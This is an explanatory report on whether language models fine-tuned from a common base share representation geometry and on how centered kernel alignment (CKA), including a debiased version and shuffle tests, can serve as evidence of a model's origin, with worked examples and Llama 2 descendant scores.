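# Do models fine-tuned from one base share a representation space, and can that show where a model came from?

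## Base models, their descendants and claims about a model's origin

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Many developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads them can train them further and release the result under a new name. Two models with different names and makers may therefore have a common ancestor, even if their answers don't reveal it. One way to check is to give both models the same texts and compare the numbers that each computes while producing an answer. Models trained from the same base often compute very similar numbers. But models with no common ancestor can also be similar internally, so it is harder to establish what the similarity proves.

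### How a model gets its weights

Training from scratch starts with random initialisation, in which a program sets every weight to a random number. The model cannot yet predict anything useful. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the next stage, pretraining, as splitting a large body of web text into word-like pieces called tokens and training the network to predict the next token. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. After very many adjustments, the model can write, translate and program.

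Almost every language model today is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A typical transformer has a few dozen layers. For each token, a layer takes in a list of numbers called a hidden state, changes it using the layer's own weights and passes it to the next layer. In the smallest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, this list has 4,096 entries. A model's representation of an input at a given layer is the hidden state it computes there, and researchers who compare models often use the one at the last token. Representations depend on the input and on the model's weights, which stay the same across inputs, so an exact copy of a model produces the same hidden states for the same text.

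Developers can train an existing model further, starting from its current weights. Fine-tuning is a fairly short round of further training on chosen examples, for instance to make the model answer questions instead of continuing them. Continued pretraining trains the model on its original task, predicting the next token, using large amounts of raw text or code, often billions of tokens. Continued pretraining mostly on code produces a code-specialised model.

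Llama 2 has well-documented descendants that went through each of these. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, trained Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens (a trillion for the largest size), with 85% of the samples drawn from code, 8% from prose about code and 7% from ordinary prose. For most sizes, the version that follows instructions, Code Llama - Instruct, needed only about 5 billion more tokens. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, then continued pretraining Code Llama on scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code, using 200 billion tokens for the 7-billion-weight version and 50 billion for the 34-billion one. The smaller Llemma has therefore had about 700 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2, all of which adjusted the weights from Meta's original run.

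Training from scratch would have been more expensive for these teams and produced weaker models. Rozière and colleagues compared the two approaches on a fixed budget, and the model that started from Llama 2 did better than one with the same architecture trained only on code.

Developers commonly call a model "base" if nobody has yet tuned it to follow instructions, as Azerbayev and colleagues do with Llemma. This report uses a stricter definition suited to questions of origin, in which a base model is one whose training began from random weights, such as Llama 2. A descendant, such as Llemma, is a model whose training started from another model's weights, however much training followed. Two models are unrelated if neither descends from the other and they have no common ancestor. Unrelated models can still come from one company. For example, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations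 to Computational Trajectories*, treat Qwen2.5-7b and Qwen2.5-14b, two sizes of the same Alibaba model, as unrelated.

### Four relations that public argument confuses

When someone alleges that one model "is really" another, they may mean that its developers copied the other model's architecture or code, reused its weights, trained on its outputs, or trained on similar data. These leave different traces, and only reusing the weights would contradict a claim that the model was trained from scratch.

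An architecture is the plan of the network, which sets how many layers it has, how wide they are, and which operations they carry out in what order. Developers commonly copy an existing plan, fill it with fresh random numbers and pretrain a new base model. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 164 language-model architectures in transformers, Hugging Face's standard library of model code. He counted how many took at least two of their three core blocks (attention, feed-forward and the decoder layer that joins them) from another model.

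| Year the library added the architecture | Architectures | Take two or more core blocks from another model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| 2024 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2025 | 48 | 39 (81%) |
| 2026, to 13 November | 43 | 38 (88%) |

Llama is the most common source, supplying 80 of the 288 borrowed blocks. Some of the rise in borrowing is an artefact, because around 2024 the library's maintainers began to write new models as edits of old ones, and Türkoğlu does not separate this from real changes in design. Still, the library's attention code for Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by only two added lines, two changed lines and a switch that is off by default. Finding Llama's code in a new model is therefore almost no evidence of where its weights came from. Reporters missed this in 2024, when they took the Chinese model Yi-34B's use of the Llama architecture to mean that it depended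 on Meta's model.

A developer who inherits a model's weights, the numbers set during training, also benefits from the computation the first developer used to train them. A developer can also inherit only some of a model's weights. For example, a model that handles pictures usually has an encoder, a separate network that turns an image into numbers for the language part to process. A developer may train the language part from random weights but reuse an encoder that has already been trained.

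A developer can also train a model on text written by another model, which researchers call distillation and which copies no weights between the two. Code Llama - Instruct combines distillation with inherited weights. To make training examples, Rozière and colleagues had the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 write 62,000 programming questions and the 7-billion-weight Code Llama write tests and solutions for them. The smallest Code Llama - Instruct descends from the smallest Llama 2, but it also learned from questions written by the largest Llama 2, from which it inherited no weights.

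Similar data is the weakest of these connections and perhaps the most common. Developers draw on the same web and often on the same public collections. Meta had not disclosed Llama 2's training data, so Azerbayev and colleagues mixed in some of the Pile, a public dataset, as a stand-in. They also used parts of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the first Llama's training data. Shared data can strongly affect how similar models are. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared 32 models by its own measure and found the highest average similarity in a category of models that shared no weights.

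Of the four, only inherited weights make the statement "trained from scratch" false. A developer who copied Llama's architecture, pretrained on the Pile and trained on a million answers bought from a competitor's model can still truthfully say this, as long as the weights began as random numbers. Training on a competitor's outputs may breach that competitor's terms of use, and it would make a claim of full independence misleading, but those are separate complaints that need different evidence.

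### Why the question comes up, and who asks it

Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models at the end of 2025. Many of them are descended from other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on the site and found about 191,000 links between a parent and a model fine-tuned from it. IBM's base model Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Its eighteen direct children were five fine-tunes and thirteen quantisations, which are copies that store the same weights with fewer digits. Only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own.

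Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family today. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as saying that the Qwen family was growing by 180 to 210 entries a day. Alibaba's own count is more than 300,000 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Some of the gap may come from models that developers published elsewhere, such as on Alibaba's own platform.

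Family trees of this kind depend on what developers declare. Laufer and colleagues built theirs from the tags on each model's page, where an uploader may name a parent or hide it by leaving the tag out. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), the tag for fine-tunes also covers distillation, so a model's listed "base" may be one from which it took no weights. Laufer and colleagues also found that a child model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues paid annotators to record derivations for the most popular models by hand, because the site's own data often lacks them.

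Licence holders have the most direct interest in knowing where a model came from, because some licences bind descendants. The Korean company Upstage lets others modify and sell its Solar model, but a derivative must put "Solar" at the front of its name and display "Built with Solar", as 서 (2026) explains in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*. Compliance with such terms is doubtful in general. Laufer and colleagues found that the child carried a different licence from its parent in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, and the changes were mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too, yet the derivatives that change the licence most often list one without that condition. These changes can be seen because the descendants declare their parent. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues,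 2024) addresses undeclared descendants, where a developer claims to have trained a model but has in fact fine-tuned or merely repackaged someone else's.

Buyers ask where a model came from because a product with its own name may be built on a model that they could download for free and whose licence terms still apply. Building products this way is legitimate and widespread. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives the example of Cursor, a maker of programming tools, whose Composer model is a fine-tune of a large Chinese model.

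Governments ask where a model came from when they pay for a national one. South Korea's science ministry runs a competition to build a national model, which was entering its third evaluation in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expected the ministry to choose two finalists in February. Digital Today reported that in the first round the ministry did not recognise models that were only fine-tuned from a foreign one, or the use of an outside encoder with "frozen" weights, meaning weights left exactly as the other developer had trained them. According to The Asia Business Daily, teams could use open-source software if they could show that they had reinitialised the weights and retrained them on their own data. Bizhankook reported that a vice minister compared using existing weights to "free-riding" on someone else's learning.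 The internet company Naver Cloud lost its place in the competition because of the rule.

The ministry required newly initialised weights as a minimum. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), it also wanted teams to develop their own architecture, data and learning processes. A model trained from scratch can therefore still fail to be "independent" in the ministry's sense. Anyone testing a claim of origin first has to find out whether the developer claimed training from scratch or this broader independence.

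### What it means to share a representation space

Researchers who write that two models "share a representation space" may mean either of two things.

Two models share geometry if they place the same inputs in the same arrangement, up to rotation and scale, so inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. They share coordinates if they use the same directions for the same information, so a tool fitted to one works unchanged on the other. For example, two maps of a town share geometry but not coordinates if one has north at the top and the other has east at the top and is drawn at twice the scale. Relative distances are the same on both maps, but a grid reference from the first gives the wrong location on the second.

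Two models can represent prompts with the same geometry but different coordinates, so a detector fitted to one can fail on the other. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and model A represents three prompts as (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. Model B represents the same prompts as (0, 6), (−8, 0) and (0, 0), with distances of 6, 8 and 10. B's triangle is A's rotated by a right angle and doubled in size, so the relative distances are the same. But a detector fitted to A that fires when the first number exceeds 1 picks out the first prompt in A and nothing in B, because the information it relies on is in the second number in B.

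A hidden state has thousands of entries, and nothing in pretraining makes entry 812 hold the same information in two models that started from different random numbers. Tang and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden spaces of different models have no matching coordinates. A descendant starts with its base's coordinates and may keep them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the hidden states of Llama 2. It was right about 80% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the unrelated Mistral. Shared coordinates are therefore stronger evidence of descent than shared geometry. But a developer can easily destroy them on purpose by reordering the entries throughout a network, which doesn't change its answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore based their method, REEF, on centered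 kernel alignment (CKA), a score of shared geometry that ignores the order of the entries.

Two models can represent text similarly because one descends from the other, or because they independently learned to predict similar text. A question about tax law will lie nearer to one about contracts than to a recipe, whoever trained the model. A high similarity score does not distinguish between these causes. Tang and colleagues measured CKA on 200 test questions, correcting for a known bias in the score. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned descendant and 0.685 against Qwen2.5-7b, which they class as unrelated to it. A tester who took the higher score as a sign of the closer relative would have chosen the wrong model. Qwen3-1.7b and Qwen2.5-7b both come from Alibaba and probably learned from much of the same text, which could explain the higher score without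 any inheritance.

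## Measuring how alike two models' representations are

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The calculation takes a few lines of code, and a reader can work small cases by hand. But two careful testers can get different scores for the same pair of models if they choose different prompts, read the hidden states at different places in each model or use different versions of the formula.

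### Choosing the prompts, the token and the layer

The tester first gives both models the same set of prompts in the same order. Zhang and colleagues use 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They tried sets of 10 to 1,000 prompts and found that most scores settled after 200 to 300. Descendants of Llama 2 scored close to 1 at every size, but unrelated models scored higher on small sets than on large ones. A test on too few prompts is therefore likely to suggest a relationship that doesn't exist. The gap between descendants and unrelated models also varied with the kind of prompt. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA and about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements for work on hate speech, so a threshold that works on one set can fail on another.

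Most testers read the hidden state at the last token. In these models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so, as Tang and colleagues point out, the last token gathers information from the whole prompt. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, average over all the tokens instead. Either method is reasonable if the tester uses the same one for both models. A common mistake is to overlook differences between tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If only one model's tokeniser adds an end marker, the tester compares that marker with the last token of the prompt itself, such as a question mark, in the other model. Printing the final token for both models catches this.

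The choice of layer also matters. Zhang and colleagues read layer 18, which is just past the middle of a 32-layer model but less than a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one, so it makes more sense to compare models of different depths at the same relative depth. The exact point within a layer matters too. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a translation transformer from different random weights and used CKA to match parts of one copy to parts of another. They found the right match 96% of the time using activations taken after one internal step and 74% of the time using activations taken after another.

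A tester who doesn't know which layers correspond may try every pair and report the best score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and some will score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers were random noise, and the best score still rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. The tester should choose which layers to compare before seeing any scores, or correct for the search with the shuffling method described below.

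### From hidden states to a score

The tester now has one matrix per model, X for the first and Y for the second. Each matrix has n rows, one per prompt, and one column for each entry in its model's hidden state. The prompts must be in the same order in both matrices.

The tester then centres the data by subtracting each column's average from that column. Hidden states often share a large offset, which would otherwise make all prompts look alike in both models.

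The tester then takes each model separately and computes the inner product of the hidden states for every pair of prompts, multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The inner product is large and positive when two hidden states point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. These inner products form two matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Both are n by n, whatever the widths of the models, so the tester can compare them entry by entry.

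The comparison uses a quantity called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. H is the centring matrix, I − 11ᵀ/n, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying by H does the centring, so it changes nothing if the tester has already centred the columns. In that case, tr(KHLH) is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. This sum is large when pairs of prompts that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

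HSIC grows if one model's numbers are larger overall, so CKA divides that out:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. The score runs from 0 to 1. This version is linear CKA. Other versions replace the inner product with a different measure of similarity between prompts. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with one of these and kept the linear version because it takes less compute.

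### Two examples by hand

Take four prompts and hidden states with two entries. Model A places the prompts at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Model B has the same points turned by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Model C places them at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Every column already averages zero, so centring changes nothing. The inner products are:

| | Models A and B | Model C |
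|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 with prompts 1 to 4 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Prompt 2 with prompts 1 to 4 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Prompt 3 with prompts 1 to 4 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Prompt 4 with prompts 1 to 4 | 0, 0, −1, 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |

A and B have the same matrix of inner products between prompts' hidden states. Multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and adding the results gives 8. Doing the same for each matrix with itself also gives 8, so CKA is 8/(√8 × √8) = 1. The two models have the same geometry even though they share no coordinates and each prompt's hidden state in A is at right angles to its hidden state in B.

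For A and C, multiplying the matching entries and adding the products again gives 8. A with itself gives 8 and C with itself gives 16, so CKA is 8/(√8 × √16), or about 0.71. Model C puts prompts 1 and 3 at the same point, and does the same with prompts 2 and 4, so it has lost the distinction within each pair. Two models can therefore score 0.71 despite a large difference between them, and the score does not mean that they are "71% the same".

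### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating a model's hidden states means multiplying X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ = I. The inner products become XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ, so CKA stays the same. The same holds for mirror images, sign flips and any reordering of the entries. Multiplying all of X by a constant c multiplies K by c², which cancels in the division. Zhang and colleagues checked this by reordering the entries of three models and, separately, multiplying them by 0.8, and the score was 1.0000 each time.

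A developer can disguise a model's origin in ways other than reordering. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *AWM* that three changes to the hidden state can survive the normalisation step in current language models, where each layer rescales its input: reordering entries, flipping signs and multiplying everything by one constant. These changes survive if the developer adjusts the related weights, while other changes generally don't survive. None of the three affects the CKA score.

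Stretching some entries more than others changes the score. Zhang and colleagues prove that what they call "column-wise scaling" leaves the score unchanged, but their proof multiplies every column by the same constant.

### Why too few prompts inflate the score

Ordinary CKA can score unrelated representations as very similar when a test uses fewer prompts than the hidden state has entries, which is nearly always the case for language models. Tang and colleagues filled two matrices, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, with unrelated random numbers. The CKA between them should have been close to 0 but was 0.976.

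To see why, suppose that both models have width d and that every entry of their representations is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. A prompt's inner product with itself is a sum of d squares that average 1, so it is about d. Its inner product with another prompt is a sum of d products that average 0, so it also averages 0 and is typically about √d in size. At a width of 8,192, the diagonal entries of K are therefore about 8,192, and the others are typically about 90 in size.

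Now multiply K by L entry by entry and add. The n diagonal entries contribute about d² each. The others have random signs and roughly cancel, which leaves nd². When the tester multiplies K by itself, the off-diagonal entries no longer cancel, because squares are positive. There are about n² of them and each contributes about d, so the total is nd² + n²d, or nd(d + n). The same holds for L. Dividing gives:

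CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(d + n)) = d / (d + n)

With 200 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, this is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976, as in the simulation. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a more general approximation for models of different widths. For equal widths it comes to d/(d + n + 1), which is practically the same.

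The high score arises because every prompt resembles itself, in any model. When the diagonal dominates both matrices, the matrices look alike whatever the models do. The formula gives these scores for pure noise:

| Width of both models | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

At a width of 4,096, a tester would need about 78,000 prompts to bring the score for noise down to 0.05. The table also shows that wider models score higher just because they are wider, so ordinary CKA can't reliably rank suspect models of different sizes.

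### The debiased score

The remedy is to drop the diagonal. Write K̃ and L̃ for the matrices of inner products with every diagonal entry set to zero. The debiased estimator is:

HSICᵤ(K, L) = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The first term is the sum of the products of matching entries, as before but without the diagonal. In the second, 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all the entries of K̃. The third uses the sum of the products of matching row totals in K̃ and L̃. The second and third terms centre the matrices, which is harder without the diagonal. Replacing HSIC with HSICᵤ in the formula for CKA gives debiased CKA, which needs at least four prompts.

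For models A and C above, the three terms are 4, 16/6 and −4. Their sum is 2.67, and dividing by n(n − 3) = 4 gives 0.67. The same steps give 0.67 for A with itself and 2.67 for C with itself, so debiased CKA is 0.67/√(0.67 × 2.67) = 0.5, compared with 0.71 before debiasing. The score for A and B is still 1.

On Tang and colleagues' random matrices, the correction lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001. Murphy and colleagues showed that it also helps with real measurements. They compared image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 images, then shuffled the scans so that each image was paired with a scan for a different image. Debiased CKA fell to zero, but ordinary CKA barely fell, so most of its original score had nothing to do with the images. Debiased CKA can range from −1 to 1, and a slightly negative score means that the tester found no similarity.

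The debiased score can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that it can be arbitrarily small, even for perfectly matched representations, if the researcher measures only a sample of both the inputs and the neurons. This mainly affects brain research, where nobody can record every neuron. Someone with a model's weights can read the whole hidden state, but a tester who keeps only a few hundred random entries to save memory would get the same error and could miss a real descendant.

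### Why real models are inflated less

Random numbers are the worst case, because they vary equally in all d directions. Real hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along a model's independent directions. A prompt's inner product with itself is then about the sum of the λs, and its inner product with another prompt has a variance equal to the sum of their squares. Repeating the calculation above gives the same formula with the width d replaced by an effective dimension:

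D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The effective dimension D equals d if all d variances are equal. If a few variances are much larger than the rest, D is small no matter how wide the model is. With 200 prompts, two unrelated models that each have an effective dimension of 50 would score 50/250 = 0.2 by chance, rather than 0.95 or more.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, unrelated models' ordinary CKA scores against Llama 2 settled below 0.2 at 200 to 300 prompts. With that few prompts, noise alone would score over 0.9 if all 4,096 dimensions counted equally, so the dimensions must count unequally. Tang and colleagues applied both ordinary and debiased CKA to newer models at layer 18. Debiasing lowered the average score for unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646, and for base models and their own instruction-tuned versions from 0.843 to 0.801. Small-sample error therefore explains only a small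 part of these high scores between unrelated models.

### Checking a score by shuffling

Instead of estimating D, a tester can measure the chance level directly by shuffling the rows of Y and computing the score again. Shuffling matches each prompt in one model with a random prompt in the other, so debiased CKA should be about zero. This is also a good check that the code is right. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports at most 0.00054 on shuffled pairs with 25,000 samples.

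Gröger and colleagues use shuffling to correct any similarity score, including those with no debiased version. The tester shuffles 200 times and sorts the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. The threshold τ is the 191st value from the lowest, which a pair with no relationship would exceed at most 5% of the time. If the real score s is below τ, the corrected score is zero. Otherwise it is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so s = 0.72 and τ = 0.30 give 0.42/0.70 = 0.60. If the tester searched many pairs of layers for the best score, they apply each shuffle to all layers of one model at once, repeat the whole search and keep the best shuffled score. Correcting each pair separately isn't enough, because in Gröger and colleagues' simulations the best of the individually corrected scores still rose with the number of layers.

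The shuffling test shows only whether two models arrange the prompts more similarly than expected by chance. Any two competent language models will pass, related or not, so a tiny p-value is no evidence that one model inherited the other's weights.

### Outlying prompts and dominant dimensions

Inner products grow with the square of distance from the mean, so a few unusual prompts can determine the CKA score. When hidden states have a single entry, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose one model gives four prompts the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and another gives them 1, 1, −1, −1. CKA is 0. Adding a fifth prompt, perhaps one in a different language, that has the value 10 in both models raises CKA to 0.91, although the models' values for the other four prompts are still uncorrelated.

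Debiasing fixes this case, giving −0.01, because a single outlier has its large inner product on the diagonal. But if a sixth prompt also has the value 10 in both models, debiasing doesn't help, and ordinary and debiased CKA are both 0.94. A tester can check for this by plotting the lengths of the centred hidden states and recomputing the score without the longest few. If the score drops sharply, it mostly reflected those prompts.

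Outliers can also be used to manipulate CKA. Murphy and colleagues review earlier experiments in which researchers raised or lowered CKA by moving a subset of a network's representations, without changing the network's behavior. These changes go beyond reordering and sign flips, which don't affect CKA.

A few dimensions can dominate the score in the same way. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA compares every direction of variation in one model with every direction in the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the two variances. If a hidden state has 4,096 independent entries, and one has 100 times the standard deviation of each of the others, that entry has 10,000 times their individual variance and the effective dimension of the whole state is about 2. A small sample would then barely inflate the CKA score, but the score would depend almost entirely on one entry.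 Two models could agree on that entry, differ in the other 4,095, and still score close to 1.

### Other scores, and what each discards

CKA is a compromise between scores that depend on the exact coordinates and scores that ignore nearly everything about them.

| Score | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cosine | The direction of each hidden state, in the model's own coordinates | The length of each hidden state |
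| Procrustes alignment | Distances between prompts | Rotation, reordering and, after rescaling, overall size |
| CKA | Inner products between prompts, mostly along the directions that vary most | Rotation, reordering and overall size |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which prompts lie closest to which | All distances beyond that ranking |
| Canonical correlation | Which patterns across prompts a model can express at all | Rotation, reordering and any stretching of individual directions |

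The direct cosine is the cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden states in the two models, averaged over prompts. It requires models of equal width. For models A and B above, it is 0, while CKA is 1. A high value on centred states would be strong evidence of inheritance, because it requires shared coordinates. Reordering the entries of one model's hidden states would be enough to produce a low value, so a low value is little evidence that the models are unrelated.

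Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that brings one model's points as close as possible to the other's. The tester computes XᵀY, factors it by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, and uses the rotation UVᵀ. Unlike CKA, this produces a map between the models, so the tester can fit it on half the prompts and see whether it works on the other half. This check matters because Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates Procrustes scores, as it does CKA scores. In 8,192 dimensions, 200 random points are all about equally far from the origin and lie in directions nearly at right angles to each other, so some rotation will carry almost any such set onto any other.

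Nearest-neighbour overlap finds each prompt's k closest prompts in each model and measures the fraction that the two sets share. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n prompts, or about 0.05 with ten neighbours and 200 prompts. This doesn't depend on the width of the representations, so the measure is much less prone to inflation. A hybrid called CKNNA applies CKA only to pairs of prompts that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula.

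Canonical correlation ignores the widest range of differences, since it is unaffected by any reversible linear change to the hidden states. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property is the same for all models whose width equals or exceeds the number of prompts, which makes it useless for comparing them. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a fine-tuned descendant and an unrelated model would get identical scores.

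Discarding more information makes a score harder to evade, but it also removes details that only inheritance would explain. The score then compares only the broad arrangement of the prompts, which can be similar even in independently trained models. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that would detect this kind of similarity. In their main test, they trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different random weights and tried to match each layer in one with its counterpart in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, and canonical correlation at most 10.6%. They counted this as a success for CKA, but none of the networks had inherited anything from another. Gröger and colleagues found agreement even between language models given captions and vision models given the matching pictures. Across 204 pairs of models, nearest-neighbour overlap remained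 above chance after correction and rose with the language model's ability.

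## How similar descendants stay to their base

Most of the evidence that descendants stay very close to their base comes from one model, Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues tested six descendants of its 7-billion-weight version, using the settings described above (200 TruthfulQA questions, layer 18 and linear CKA). In October 2026 Tang and colleagues repeated the test, reading the last token at the same layer.

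| Descendant | Purpose | Further training, in tokens | Score, 2024 | Score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | Finance | 5 million | 0.9950 | 0.9978 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Conversation | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9997 |
| WizardMath | Mathematics | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 0.9998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | Chinese | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 0.9993 |
| Code Llama | Code | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 0.9950 |
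| Llemma | Mathematics | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 0.9979 |

All twelve scores are above 0.994, while unrelated models averaged 0.22 at the same layer in the first test. The amount of training makes almost no difference. In the 2024 run, the finance model ended up slightly further from Llama 2 after 5 million tokens than Llemma did after 700 billion. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds a medical descendant, Meditron-7B, which scored 0.9978 after 48 billion tokens. The paper's other REEF scores for Llama 2 match the 2024 ones to the fourth decimal place, so they are probably copies and don't count as a third measurement.

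Llemma started from Code Llama, so its 700 billion tokens include the 500 billion already used to train Code Llama, and the last two rows of the table overlap. Zeng and colleagues give 520 billion for Code Llama, which would bring Llemma's total to 720 billion. Either total is about a third of the 2 trillion tokens that Meta used to pretrain Llama 2.

These are ordinary CKA scores, which can be too high when computed from too few prompts. This bias would have raised the unrelated models' scores too, so it can't be the main reason for the result. But debiased scores could be somewhat lower, and 200 prompts are too few to justify reporting four decimal places.

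### How close is 0.995?

A simple model converts a CKA score into an amount of change. Suppose each hidden state in the descendant equals the base's hidden state plus a random change, and the changes are spread across directions in the same proportions as the hidden states. With enough prompts, CKA is then 1/(1 + r²), where r is the typical size of the change divided by the typical size of the centred hidden state.

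| CKA | Size of the change relative to the hidden state |
|---|---|
| 0.995 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 23% |
| 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.67 | 70% |

By this reckoning "near-identical" is a fair description of a model at 0.995 and a poor one of a model at 0.80.

The real changes may not be spread so evenly, and CKA can stay high despite them if a few directions have much more variance than the rest. For example, a hidden state might have one direction with variance 100 and a hundred directions with variance 1 each. If further training leaves the large direction alone and replaces the other hundred with unrelated numbers, half of the total variance is new, but CKA is still 100²/(100² + 100 × 1²), or about 0.99.

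Something like this may be happening in Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues also compared every layer of the base with every layer of its descendants. Matching layers averaged 0.9930, while all pairs of layers averaged 0.9585. Since the score barely differs between early and late layers, it must reflect something that persists through most of the network, which could be a few dominant directions. A tester can check this by removing the entries with the largest variance from both models and recomputing the score. Until someone does, 0.995 is good evidence that the main features of Llama 2's geometry survived, but weaker evidence about the finer ones.

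### Newer models and their instruction-tuned versions

Newer models stay less similar to their base. Using REEF's settings, Tang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models: Falcon3-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Mistral-7b, OLMo-2-7b, Qwen3-1.7b and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The average similarity between the two versions was 0.843, or 0.801 after debiasing. Qwen3-1.7b had a debiased score of 0.674. In the simple model above, this implies that instruction tuning changed its hidden states by about 70% of their size.

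The similarity gap between related and unrelated models also shrank, from nearly 0.8 in the Llama 2 test to 0.125 among the newer models (0.843 for related pairs against 0.718 for unrelated ones), or 0.155 after debiasing. In a larger pool, which included fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions of the same seven models, related pairs averaged 0.889.

Small-sample error accounts for about 0.04 of the drop from the Llama 2 scores. The choice of layer is an unlikely cause, because both versions of a model have the same depth, so layer 18 is the same layer in each.

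Heavier post-training is probably what would move a descendant's representations furthest from its base's. Vicuna's developers tuned Llama 2 on 370 million tokens, whereas developers now often put an instruction-tuned model through several stages, including reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards the model for good answers. But reinforcement learning alone needn't move the representations far, judging by results from Zeng and colleagues, who ran REEF on 60 descendants and 90 unrelated pairs.

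The paper reports the descendants' results as Z-scores, which give the distance from the average unrelated pair in standard deviations. It also lists the unrelated pairs' CKA scores in full. These have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so the descendants' approximate CKA scores can be recovered. A Z-score of 1.94, for example, gives 0.45 + 1.94 × 0.28, or 0.99. The published Z-scores are unsigned, but for reinforcement learning, continued pretraining and pruning, the paper's accuracy figures show whether each score is above or below the mean.

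Of ten descendants made with reinforcement learning or similar training on human preferences, eight scored about 0.94 or higher, including descendants of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B. The other two, both from Mistral-7B, scored about 0.87 and 0.79. Most of the ten were modest projects by outside developers, though, and a company's own instruction tuning may change a model much more.

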